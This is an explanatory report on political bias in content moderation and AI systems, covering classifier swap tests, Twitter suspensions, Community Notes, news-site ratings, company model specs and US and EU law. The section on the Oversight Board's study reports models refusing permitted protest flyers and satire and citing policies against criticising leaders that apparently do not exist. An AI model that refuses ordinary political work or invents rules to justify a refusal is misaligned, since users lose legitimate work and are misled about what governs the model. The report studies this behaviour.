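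A company might try to satisfy Party A by lowering the threshold for Party B until that party also had 240 flags. If the number of correct flags stayed at 80, the other 160 would be on innocent messages. The classifier would then flag 17.8 percent of Party B's innocent messages, compared with 10 percent of Party A's. When the parties behave differently, an imperfect classifier generally can't give them both equal flag rates and equal error rates, so someone has to choose which kind of neutrality matters more.

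The same totals could come from unequal mistakes. Each party might use the technique in 150 messages, with the classifier catching 120 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 120 other messages from Party A and 50 from Party B, the totals would again be 240 and 170. The same ambiguity arises when a platform suspends one party's supporters more often than the other's. To tell the two situations apart, someone has to read a sample of messages from each party, including ones the classifier didn't flag, and decide which use the technique.

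That check can't reveal a fault in the definition, because the people reading the sample apply the same definition. Suppose a rule defines flag-waving as praising the nation to win support. Party A's candidates praise "real Americans" in 200 messages. Party B's candidates praise "working families" in 200 messages but mention the nation in only 100 of them. Both parties are flattering the voters they want, but the rule counts 200 cases for Party A and 100 for Party B. The table above would look the same, and a careful auditor would conclude that Party A waves the flag more.

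The 2019 definition of flag-waving is broader and includes appeals to feelings about race, gender or political preference. Jose and colleagues give an example that praises someone for delivering for "the Hispanic community". But a broad definition helps only if the classifier is trained on examples of every kind, and most of the articles in that corpus came from right-wing outlets.

The size of the gap between channels also depends on which technique a classifier penalizes. Dutta and colleagues found that Fox supported Republican views more than it attacked Democratic ones, while MSNBC and CNN attacked Republican views more than they supported Democratic ones. Fox was further from neutral in both support and attacks, but a rule against one-sided praise would make the channels look further apart than a rule against one-sided attacks would.

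### Changing only the name

A swap test can show whether a classifier treats the same sentence differently depending on which party it names. The tester takes hundreds of sentences such as "Republicans are lying to you about the hospital", changes "Republicans" to "Democrats", and compares how often the classifier flags each version. If it flags 70 percent of the sentences with one name and 50 percent with the other, a difference in how the parties speak can't be the reason, because the wording is otherwise identical.

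The tester can also change who is speaking. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos and attributed each to four parties in turn. They asked two OpenAI models and two Meta models whether each statement was positive, negative or neutral about immigration. On their more cautious estimate, naming the left-wing Greens made a "positive" answer 13.9 percentage points more likely than naming no party did, and naming the far-right Freedom Party made a "negative" answer 17.2 points more likely.

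In an earlier study by Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer, ten human coders did the same task. Only the Green and Freedom Party labels affected the coders' answers, but the labels of the two more moderate parties also affected the models' answers. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers analysed both sets of answers in the same way, the Green label raised the chance of a "positive" answer by 22 percentage points for the coders and 46 for the models.

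Some of this may be sensible reading. One of the statements, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", could mean almost anything, but someone who knows it came from the Freedom Party has good reason to expect tighter limits. The party's name is much weaker evidence about whether the sentence uses loaded language than about what the policy means, so a gap in a swap test is more suspicious when the question is about style.

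The same message can also be true of one party and false of the other. If one party's members voted to close the emergency room and the other's voted against, "They closed your ER" is fair criticism of the first party and a false accusation against the second. A judge looking for exaggeration or misplaced fear should treat the two versions differently. Whether a message counts as populist can similarly depend on the party, since an attack on "the people running this county" targets an elite only if the party named is in power.

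A judge can also pass the swap test and still be unfair. For example, a judge that flags "real Americans" whichever party the sentence names will pass, but it will flag Republicans more often if they use the phrase more. A company could even guarantee a perfect result by blanking out every party's name before the text reaches the judge, but this wouldn't change how the judge treats phrases that only one party uses.

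To test for that kind of unfairness, we would have to swap whole idioms instead of names. Someone would have to decide which Democratic phrase serves the same purpose as "real Americans". "Working families" is one possibility, but a Republican might call it only a description, and a Democrat might say the same of "real Americans" if her own party used it.

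## What have disputes over content moderation shown?

Americans have argued for years about whether technology companies and rating services treat one party's speech more harshly than the other's. Four of these disputes are well documented: Twitter's suspensions after the 2020 election, the notes that users of X (Twitter's name since 2023) write under each other's posts, the ratings that steer advertisers away from some news sites, and Meta's decision to stop paying American fact-checkers. Most of the arguments were about false claims or poor sources, and only the news ratings gave much weight to tone.

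### Twitter's suspensions

In the vice-presidential debate of October 2024, J.D. Vance accused big technology companies of "silencing their fellow citizens". The same week, *Nature* published *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh 2024), a study of whether Twitter had suspended more conservatives, and why. Mosleh and four colleagues sampled 9,000 people who had used election hashtags in October 2020, half of whom had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group.

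The Trump group had also shared more links to unreliable news sites. The researchers asked eight professional fact-checkers to rate the reliability of 60 news sites. Many conservatives distrust fact-checkers, so the researchers also used ratings from 970 ordinary Americans. In *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*, Mosleh and Rand (2022) balanced such ratings by averaging the Democrats' and Republicans' scores separately, then averaging the two results, so that each party counted equally.

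By the balanced ratings, the typical Trump supporter in the sample had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the typical Biden supporter. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* reports that a large gap remained when the researchers used only the Republicans' ratings. The public rated the *New York Post* fairly well and gave the lowest ratings to obscure sites such as Before It's News, so it wasn't simply marking down conservative outlets.

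As with a classifier that flags one party more often, the unequal totals alone don't show whether Twitter was biased. Twitter would have suspended more of the Trump group whether it was enforcing a neutral rule against misinformation or its moderators were prejudiced against Trump supporters. Reason points out that nobody outside the company knows why it suspended these users. Misinformation may not have been the main cause. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Twitter removed more than 70,000 accounts for promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory, which attracted far more Trump supporters than Biden supporters. To look for bias, researchers would need to know why Twitter suspended each user and compare users from the two groups who behaved similarly.

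Mosleh's co-author David Rand also cautions that the users were not typical Americans and that the study covers one period. Trump supporters had an unusual reason to share false claims after an election they believed was stolen. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites*, a study of 3.4 million tweets from politicians, found that the gap between the parties in Congress had widened since 2016, while the gap between left and right in Germany and Britain was smaller and had hardly changed. A moderation rule that produces equal results in one country or decade could therefore produce very unequal results in another.

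### Letting opponents decide together

Community Notes, X's system for correcting misleading posts, leaves the judgment to users. Anyone in the programme can write a note under a post, and others rate whether the note is helpful. X shows the note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

X publishes the formula. In simplified form, it predicts each rating like this:

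Rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's slant)

The program estimates all of these from the ratings themselves. If two groups of people keep rating notes in opposite ways, it places them at opposite ends of a scale, without using any information about their party. The last term then accounts for any support that a note gets from only one end. The rest is the note's helpfulness, which must generally reach 0.4 for X to show the note.

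Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes from 0 to 1, and the average and the raters' generosity add up to 0.2.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average from 80 left-leaning raters | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Average from 20 right-leaning raters | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Average of all 100 ratings | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Midpoint between the two groups | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Helpfulness (midpoint minus 0.2) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
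| Does X show the note? | No | Yes |

A simple average would favour Note A because there are more people on the left. The formula favours Note B, which both groups like.

If Twitter's old moderators had punished Republicans out of prejudice, we might expect this system, in which users propose and rate notes, to treat the parties more equally. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) tested this in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, using 218,382 notes proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. About 60 percent of those notes were on posts by Republicans. Among the 19,569 notes that raters found helpful, 70 percent were.

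In a random sample of posts, Democrats wrote more than Republicans did, even after Elon Musk bought the company, so the gap did not arise simply because Republicans were more numerous. The researchers also considered whether it arose because Democrats wrote most of the notes. In that case, requiring agreement from both sides should have narrowed the gap, but it widened.

This is good evidence against the simplest charge of bias, but the people who correct Republican posts might write better notes, with clearer sources, so more of their notes would succeed even if the posts were no worse. The size of the gap also depends on how the researchers identified each poster's party. With two other methods, the ratio was 1.7 or 2.1 instead of 2.3.

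The system also misses many misleading posts, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) argue in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* that the agreement rule is the reason. A correction that angers one side can't win that side's support, however accurate it is. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* describes another barrier, which blocks notes whose early ratings split sharply along ideological lines. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox*, based on more than a year of X's data, finds the system least effective on polarizing topics. The 2.3 ratio therefore covers only the misleading posts that both sides were willing to correct, and it doesn't show which party posts more of the rest.

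Even a clearly false claim can go uncorrected. After a vote in Los Angeles, a rumour spread that one update to the count had contained no ballots for a candidate named Pratt. Agents of Influence's *Why X's Community Notes is struggling* reports that county records contradicted the rumour and a prosecutor aligned with Trump's movement publicly called it false, but no Community Note appeared.

### Knowing your partner's party

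Volunteers on X write their notes alone, and those with opposing politics interact only by rating each other's notes. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would write better notes together. Each of 432 Democrats and Republicans wrote a note on a misleading political post alone, then discussed it online with a partner and agreed on a joint version. The researchers told half of the pairs which party their partner supported.

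Experts gave the individual notes an average of 2.9 out of 10 for helpfulness and the joint notes 3.4. Some of that improvement may have come from having a second try, because everyone wrote alone first. But all pairs had that second try, so it doesn't explain why joint notes scored 0.76 points higher than individual ones when partners didn't know each other's party and only 0.16 higher when they did. Democrats and Republicans who rated the same notes saw no average gain when partners knew each other's party.

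The drop also occurred in pairs who supported the same party, so hostility between opponents can't fully explain it. Pairs who knew each other's party lengthened their notes less, but this accounted for only part of the difference.

Mixed pairs did have an advantage on Republican posts, where they improved their notes by 0.78 points, compared with 0.11 for pairs of Republicans. On Democratic posts, the mix of parties made no clear difference. A company that wants political opponents to judge speech together might therefore do better to recruit from both parties without announcing who belongs to which. Party membership would be harder to hide when the subject is political style, since people often reveal their politics by what they find offensive.

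### Grading the news for sensational language

The Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit organisation, rates news sites so that advertisers can avoid those likely to mislead readers. Its *Disinformation Risk Assessment* (2022) covered 69 American sites. The ten rated riskiest included *The Federalist*, Newsmax, *The Daily Wire*, the *New York Post* and the libertarian magazine *Reason*. The ten rated safest included NPR, the Associated Press and *The New York Times*.

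GDI wrote that the truth of specific facts is extremely difficult to assess at scale, so it looked for other warning signs. Half of a site's score came from what its reviewers saw in 20 articles, and the other half from how the site was run. The table shows each part's contribution, calculated from GDI's published weights.

| What reviewers assessed | Share of total score |
|---|---|
| Sensational language and images | 14.3% |
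| Ridicule of people or groups, and claims that a group is inferior | 14.3% |
| Bias, including misrepresented facts, bad logic and missing views | 7.1% |
| Sources, attribution and accurate headlines | 10.7% |
| Factual opening and byline | 3.6% |
| Ownership, funding and published policies | 50% |

The Global Disinformation Index gave sensational language alone twice as much weight as the quality and number of an article's sources. Its stated reason was that restrained language indicates neutral, fact-based reporting. That may be true on average, but an article's tone doesn't establish whether it is accurate.

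GDI described negative targeting as ridicule, derogatory remarks or unsupported distrust, and excluded criticism backed by solid reasoning and evidence. One of its examples of a targeted institution was the police after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, because writers criticised them heavily before anyone had investigated how long they took to act. In January 2024, the US Justice Department concluded that the police response had failed badly. Some of the early articles may still have been reckless, but a reviewer who marked them down for hostility would have penalised writers whose anger turned out to be justified.

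Tone was not the main reason for most of the low ratings, however. If a site had raised its score for sensational language from 45 to 95, its total would have risen by only 3.6 points, while GDI's middle risk categories were each more than 11 points wide. *Reason* scored zero on three measures of published policies, which covered bylines, fact-checking and corrections, and reader comments. Full marks on all three would have added 25 points and moved it from high risk to low risk with no change to its articles. Few sites got full marks on any measure, but the calculation shows that advertisers can learn little from the label "disinformation risk" about whether a magazine's articles are true.

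AllSides, a rival rater, objected that GDI had combined bias with disinformation and had not disclosed its reviewers' politics. It also argued that several of the sites GDI had rated safe had published false stories. *The Washington Examiner*, a conservative outlet, portrayed GDI's government funding as support for an attempt to blacklist conservative media.

GDI had three people review each article without seeing its author or outlet, and the articles that ridiculed someone targeted Democrats and Republicans equally often. Hiding the outlet's name may have reduced prejudice, but a reader can usually guess an opinion article's politics from what it argues. GDI ranked the *New York Post* among its ten riskiest sites, although the balanced panel in the Twitter study had found it fairly trustworthy. The two ratings measured different things, so both could be right, but a publisher could reasonably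 ask which one an advertiser should follow.

### NewsGuard and the US government

NewsGuard, a commercial rival, gives less weight to tone. Its nine published criteria include whether a site repeatedly publishes false content, corrects its errors and discloses its owner. One criterion covers deceptive headlines, but none covers emotional language in general. NewsGuard has still faced similar accusations.

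In November 2024, Brendan Carr, a Federal Communications Commission member who later became its chair, accused NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel". Andrew Ferguson, who later led the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that NewsGuard seemed to give major left-leaning outlets a free pass. In May 2025, the FTC demanded NewsGuard's records going back to 2018, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. The company handed over more than 41,000 pages.

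NewsGuard's *Petition to Quash* (2026) defended the ratings by pointing to right-leaning outlets that scored higher than left-leaning ones. Such examples show that NewsGuard doesn't always favour the left, but not whether it does on average. Lawyers from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, represented NewsGuard when it sued the FTC in February 2026. FIRE (2026) called the ratings journalism protected by the First Amendment and accused the government of using its power to punish them. The FTC denied retaliating and said it was investigating whether advertising companies had acted together unlawfully.

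In April 2026, the FTC settled with three large advertising companies and dropped its demand. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026) reports that the agency also dropped similar demands to GDI and Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the press.

The settlements left NewsGuard with a bigger problem than the demand for records. The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) restricts how GroupM, which trades as WPP Media, can place advertisements for ten years. WPP Media can't direct clients' money according to political viewpoints, which the order defines to include judgments that news is "misinformation" or "bias". It also can't use journalistic standards set by someone else. An advertiser can still ask for a list of sites to avoid, but WPP Media can't offer that list to other clients.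 The company did not admit wrongdoing. A later FTC announcement says that the six largest advertising companies are now all under similar orders.

The FTC argues that the companies had agreed on common standards to avoid competing with each other. NewsGuard argues that the orders stop it from selling ratings to its most important customers. In April, a judge refused to block the FTC's actions, saying that NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that appeal judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm. The hearing was in early October 2026, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

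The order's list of forbidden criteria does not include sensational language, so an advertising company might be able to avoid sites it considers sensational, but not sites it considers untruthful. If courts read the order that way, it would favour judging style over accuracy, even though accuracy is easier to check.

### Meta drops its fact-checkers

From 2016, Meta paid independent organisations to check posts on Facebook, and later Instagram. When they rated a post false, Meta attached a warning and usually showed the post to fewer people. The fact-checkers weren't supposed to rate opinions, and Meta exempted posts by politicians, so the programme did not cover a candidate's own speeches.

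On January 7, 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and adopt notes similar to X's. He said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created. Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, wrote that experts have biases like everyone else, and that these affected which claims they chose to check and how. He also said Meta had been restricting too much legitimate political debate.

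The International Fact-Checking Network, which certified the organisations Meta worked with, replied in an open letter that Meta had required them to be nonpartisan. It also pointed out that they had never removed posts or decided the penalties, because Meta kept those powers. This answers the charge of censorship better than the charge of bias, because a fact-checker could publish only correct articles and still be unfair if it examined mostly one party's claims.

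Meta's version of the notes started in April 2025. Renault and colleagues observe that the results from X undermine one reason for the change, because Republicans are likely to receive more corrections even without professional fact-checkers. But the change might still increase trust if people accept corrections more readily from other users than from experts.

Meta's early figures don't show whether replacing fact-checkers with user-written notes was a good decision. The company said that the number of posts it wrongly removed or restricted in the United States fell by about half between the end of 2024 and early 2025, but that was before the notes began, and the figure doesn't measure how far false claims spread. In September 2025, Guy Rosen, a Meta executive, said that users had written about 15,000 notes and that Meta had published 6 percent of them. On X, according to studies cited by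 Juncosa and colleagues, only 13.55 percent of posts with a proposed note ever display one, after an average wait of 26 hours. These figures suggest that many false posts spread without a correction, though some of the unpublished notes were surely wrong or unnecessary. To judge Meta's decision, researchers would have to compare how many false claims people saw and believed under each system.

### What happens when there is nothing to look up?

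A rule about political style would probably produce unequal results too, and the side flagged more often would probably call it biased. The company would find that charge harder to answer than Twitter would have. The researchers who studied Twitter could show that Republicans themselves distrusted the sites that Trump supporters shared, but the parties may not agree in the same way about tone.

In *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, researchers asked 3,057 Americans which kinds of content would make them block, mute or unfollow someone. Democrats were more likely to say they would block a person for posts that were false, "mean or nasty", or racist or sexist, while Republicans were more likely to say they would do so for "woke" posts. Respondents were predicting their own behaviour, and a complaint about "woke" posts concerns politics as well as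 tone. Still, a panel with equal numbers from each party might produce an average that reflects neither party's view.

Which party is more sensitive depends on the kind of language. In Sap and colleagues' research on toxic language, conservatives found swearing more offensive than liberals did. A platform that banned rudeness could therefore annoy either party, depending on whether it meant insults or swear words.

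Publishers also need to know how to correct what reviewers criticize. *Reason* could have answered part of GDI's criticism by publishing a corrections policy. A writer whose article is called sensational can tone down the next one, but she can't look up how much emotion reviewers will accept.

The same difficulty would affect Community Notes. Juncosa and colleagues found that notes tended to gain more in helpfulness when their writers added more links, whether the raters were experts, Democrats or Republicans. If someone posted the flood leaflet that exaggerated the yearly risk to 1 in 5, a note writer could link to the engineers' report, and people on both sides of the vote could read the real figure. Someone who wrote a note calling the accurate leaflet too frightening would have no such document to link to. Supporters of the wall would probably rate that note unhelpful, opponents might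 rate it helpful, and X would not show it.

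## Who has the power to decide today?

The company that trains an AI system makes most of the choices about how it writes, within limits that governments and courts impose. A resident who finds the flood leaflet too frightening can rate a note about it on X, but she has no comparable say in how an AI system would write the leaflet. No company, government or court appears to have banned populist framing or simple language as such. However, many of their rules use broad words such as "manipulation" and "ideological", and whoever interprets those words can decide which styles they cover.

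### What the companies' rules cover

OpenAI gives itself final authority over its models. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the rules, developers direct their own applications within those rules, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. A firm that sells speechwriting software could therefore tell the model to avoid attacks on elites, and a candidate using the software might not be able to override that instruction.

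Mowshowitz compared the October 2026 revision with the previous version and found the firmest limits unchanged. In OpenAI's 2025 text, these included a commitment not to let anyone use the models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or for eroding participation in civic life. Because the limits concern purpose and scale, one populist speech wouldn't breach them, but 10,000 versions of it aimed at anxious parents might.

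The revision also dropped most of OpenAI's guidance on style, but that guidance covered the assistant's own manner, including kindness and curiosity, rather than how candidates should talk. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. It wants them to follow the chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result. If OpenAI adopted a rule against populist rhetoric, it would therefore expect its models to obey.

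Anthropic gives its model more guidance on political tone. Under Claude's Constitution, the model should by default prefer neutral words to loaded ones and not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. When asked, it should be willing to make the strongest case for a view it doesn't hold, in terms its supporters would recognise. This guidance and the condition that appeals to emotion must be accurate and relevant are the closest any of these companies comes to naming a persuasive style. The preference for neutral words applies to Claude's own voice, so a candidate can still ask for a speech in loaded language.

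The constitution also includes a test for manipulation. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. The test resembles the hidden-influence account and has the same difficulty with open appeals to fear.

The two companies have also differed over campaign work. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies banned campaigning. A month earlier, Anthropic had dropped a similar ban but kept its prohibitions on deceptive political content and on targeting voters. Under those policies, the candidate who wanted a speech about the hospital could use Claude but not ChatGPT.

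In November 2025, Anthropic published an evaluation that used 1,350 pairs of prompts to check whether its models treat left and right alike. Each pair contains the same request made from opposite political sides, such as for an essay on why the Democrats' or the Republicans' approach to health care is better. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compare the depth and quality of the two answers. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95 percent of pairs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 in 66 percent. Anthropic was evaluating its own models, but it released the test so that others could repeat it.

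A model could do well on this test by making everyone's speeches dull. If a left-wing and a right-wing candidate both asked for populist speeches and both received briefing notes, the two answers would match. This would hurt outsiders in either party most, because they tend to rely more on populist language than incumbents do, and comparing left with right wouldn't reveal their disadvantage.

In September 2025, Google added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities it watches for in its most advanced models. The threshold depends on results instead of wording. A model reaches it if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm would be likely. A model that changed millions of minds with invented facts could reach the threshold however calm its tone, and hysterical language wouldn't be enough if it persuaded nobody.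 Google still has to decide which changes of mind are harmful, and its researchers' list of eight manipulative cues doesn't settle that.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities it formally tracks. It left the subject to its Model Spec and usage policies, which it can revise whenever it likes.

### The training job that OpenAI rejected

El and Zou encountered one of OpenAI's unwritten limits when they tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini on campaign speeches. OpenAI's system flagged the job as election-related and rejected it. The researchers took this as a sign that companies guard election topics strictly.

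The system was filtering by topic, not style. It would probably also have rejected a job that used the same kind of speeches to make a model less populist. A topic filter has the advantage of not favouring either party's way of talking, but it also blocks harmless work, including research on how to prevent the changes that El and Zou found.

The rejection didn't affect Qwen and Llama, which anyone with a suitable graphics processor can train without permission. OpenAI therefore has the most control over the political style of people who have to rent a model from it. A national campaign could hire an engineer to get around the restriction, but a candidate for county office probably couldn't.

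### Who can get a protest flyer?

Published rules don't always predict what a model will write. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, tested ten models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). It asked each model for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about political leaders and institutions in ten places.

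Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States) have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The Board chose four targets in each place, such as a named leader or the government as a whole, and repeated every request five times. This produced up to 2,000 requests for each group. On average, the models refused 34 percent of the requests about places that actively enforce such laws and 14 percent of those about the other five.

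Some of the extra refusals may have been meant to protect the user. The flyer request mentioned a protest in the country, where handing out the flyer could lead to arrest, and Claude Opus 4 warned in one reply that such material might put people at risk. Other refusals are harder to defend. Gemini 3 Pro would not criticise the King of Thailand and cited the country's laws against insulting the monarchy, although the Board sent its requests from Australia. Some models claimed to have a policy against criticising named leaders such as Xi Jinping, then wrote flyers attacking Donald Trump and King Charles.

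The Oversight Board found no sign that such policies existed, and it warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable. A user who challenged the refusal would be arguing against a rule the model may have made up.

The Board does not claim to know the cause. The models may have learned local taboos from their training texts, or a company may have restricted them deliberately. The ten places also differ in many ways besides their speech laws, and the Board used only English. The study is good evidence that these models were less willing to criticise some governments than others, but weak evidence that the laws caused the difference.

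The test also picked up one kind of change in style, because the Board counted a limerick with no criticism in it as a refusal. But the test didn't measure how sharp the criticism in the successful flyers was, so a model that wrote a furious flyer about the British government and a polite one about the Turkish government would have counted as complying both times.

When the Board asked for opinions instead of flyers, the models refused about equally often for both groups. When they did answer, they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive places, usually because of the legal risk or the danger. This may be sensible advice for a single user, but a government that arrests protesters benefits if millions of people receive it.

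### Washington as a customer

The US government can influence AI companies by deciding what to buy. In July 2025, President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers of these models may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

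The order's examples of objectionable ideas include critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. The American left is more likely to defend these ideas, so companies have a much clearer warning about left-wing bias than about right-wing bias.

Under guidance the White House budget office issued in December 2025, agencies must write the order's principles into their contracts, obtain documents about how each model works, and give employees a way to report biased answers. Neither the order nor the guidance sets a standard for tone, so a contracting officer would have to use her own judgment to decide whether "working families" or "real Americans" was neutral language.

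The order applies only to models the government buys, and the government has wide freedom to choose what it pays for. But a company that doesn't want to maintain a separate model for federal agencies may train the same preferences into the model it sells to everyone.

### Is hidden steering a deceptive business practice?

A second order, Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, targets state laws on AI. It directed the FTC to address those that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models". On July 1, 2026, the FTC (2026) responded with a proposed policy statement, which its commissioners approved 2 to 0. The statement would apply to chatbots for the general public as well as those that agencies buy.

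According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the FTC argues that companies have advertised their chatbots as tools that try to give the most accurate answer possible, and that customers rely on this. If a company secretly trains its chatbot to put another objective first, the product doesn't match the advertising. The FTC would treat that as deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act if the mismatch was likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that mattered to her decisions.

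The main example of deception is a company that, without telling users, trains its model to correct what its developers see as "historical injustices" in the facts. Ordinary mistakes don't count. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), a company could also be at fault if it changed its model's answers because of political or public pressure. Companies can pursue objectives other than accuracy if they disclose them prominently, but a line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough.

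The proposal also names Colorado's AI law, which can make companies liable for discriminatory results. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, report that training a chatbot to avoid answers that discriminate against particular groups could break federal law. The FTC argues that federal law overrides a state law if the state law would force a company to deceive its customers. No court has yet tested this argument.

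If a company adopted El and Zou's label and quietly trained its assistant to avoid populist framing, the FTC could call this an undisclosed ideological objective. The company could reply that the milder speeches were just as accurate, so customers still got what the advertisements promised. PPC Land points out that the proposal doesn't define the line between routine safety training and ideological steering. Even publishing the rule in a long document like the Model Spec might not satisfy the FTC, since few customers would read it.

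Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. One of their objections is that there is no unaltered model for a company to return to. A model isn't much use until developers choose which replies to reward, so every assistant reflects somebody's preferences. The objection is especially convincing for style, since there is no factual standard for how much fear a political message should evoke.

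The groups also argue that the FTC has no evidence about what customers expect. The agency cites no survey, and the advertisements it quotes make different promises. xAI sells its chatbot Grok as "truth-seeking", while Anthropic describes Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". The proposal does cite a finding that more than 90 percent of users don't check a chatbot's answers any further. This suggests that people trust chatbots, but not that they expect them to have no political outlook.

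Their most serious concern is that the government would decide what is true. They ask readers to imagine an agency telling newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a permanent warning about their ideology. A future commission with different politics could use the same power against a chatbot's answers about climate change or vaccines. The groups also regard the required disclosure as forced speech, because a company would have to announce that it had put ideology ahead of accuracy.

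These objections are weaker against a narrow version of the FTC's theory. If a company advertised that it had never trained its chatbot to favour any political view, and its own records showed that it had, the FTC could treat this as an ordinary false claim about a product. The groups accept that the agency may pursue companies for such claims. They also think the law might allow requiring companies to publish existing factual documents, such as a chatbot's standing instructions.

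The proposal would not be binding even if finalized, because a policy statement only explains how an agency intends to apply existing law, but it could still make companies cautious. It appears not to have been finalized yet. The comment period closed on July 31, 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) lists processing the comments as the next stage.

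### What the First Amendment allows

The First Amendment limits the government's power over speech, but not that of private companies. The leading case for technology companies is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media platforms moderated posts. The Supreme Court reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it chooses which posts to display and how. It added that it is not the government's job to decide "the right balance of private expression".

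If the same reasoning covers chatbots, a company could refuse to write populist speeches and the government couldn't order it to be more balanced. Courts haven't settled whether it does. The Court sent both cases back to lower courts for more analysis, and neither was about chatbots. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output of the companion service Character.AI as protected speech.

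A law against a political style would be much harder to defend than a company's rule. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for wearing a jacket with an obscene slogan against the military draft. The state argued that he could have made his point politely. The Court answered that people often choose words "as much for their emotive as their cognitive force", and that the Constitution protects both. A ban on fearful or angry campaign speech would directly conflict with this decision.

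Even false statements have considerable protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals. California later passed a law restricting deceptive AI-made images, audio and video of candidates near elections. A man who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris sued, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck the law down for violating the First Amendment. The judge also struck down a related law requiring large platforms to remove such material, because it conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

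One judge's ruling doesn't bind the rest of the country, and a narrower law might survive. But a state that struggles to ban a fabricated video of a candidate will have even more trouble banning an alarming tone in an accurate leaflet. American voters who want protection from manipulative styles therefore depend mostly on companies. Candidates who think a company's rule is unfair can't use the First Amendment against it.

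### What Europe bans

The European Union's AI Act does ban some manipulation. Under Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, nobody may sell or use an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. It appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision.
3. It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
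4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban applies even if the company did not intend the second and third results, because it covers a system's effects as well as its purpose. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation and are likely to cause significant harm.

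The populist hospital message would almost certainly be legal if an AI system wrote it. Readers can see that a candidate wants their votes, and electing someone who promises to reopen an emergency room is not a significant harm. The accurate flood leaflet should also be legal. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 5 distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotion as well as reason if it is open and respects people's freedom to choose.

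The exaggerated leaflet is a closer case, because telling voters that the yearly risk is 1 in 5 instead of 1 in 50 could well be a deceptive technique that changes how they vote. But the likely result is a higher property tax that pays for a real flood wall, and a regulator would struggle to call that significant harm. The ban would fit better if a chatbot posed as a neutral adviser, learned that a pensioner was terrified of floods and frightened her into giving her savings to the campaign.

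Article 5 therefore depends much more on harm than on style. This protects emotional and populist speech but leaves out the gradual damage that worries many critics. If thousands of messages each lowered trust in elections a little, significant harm would be hard to trace to any one decision. The ban also covers only AI systems, so a candidate who wrote the exaggerated leaflet herself would not break it.

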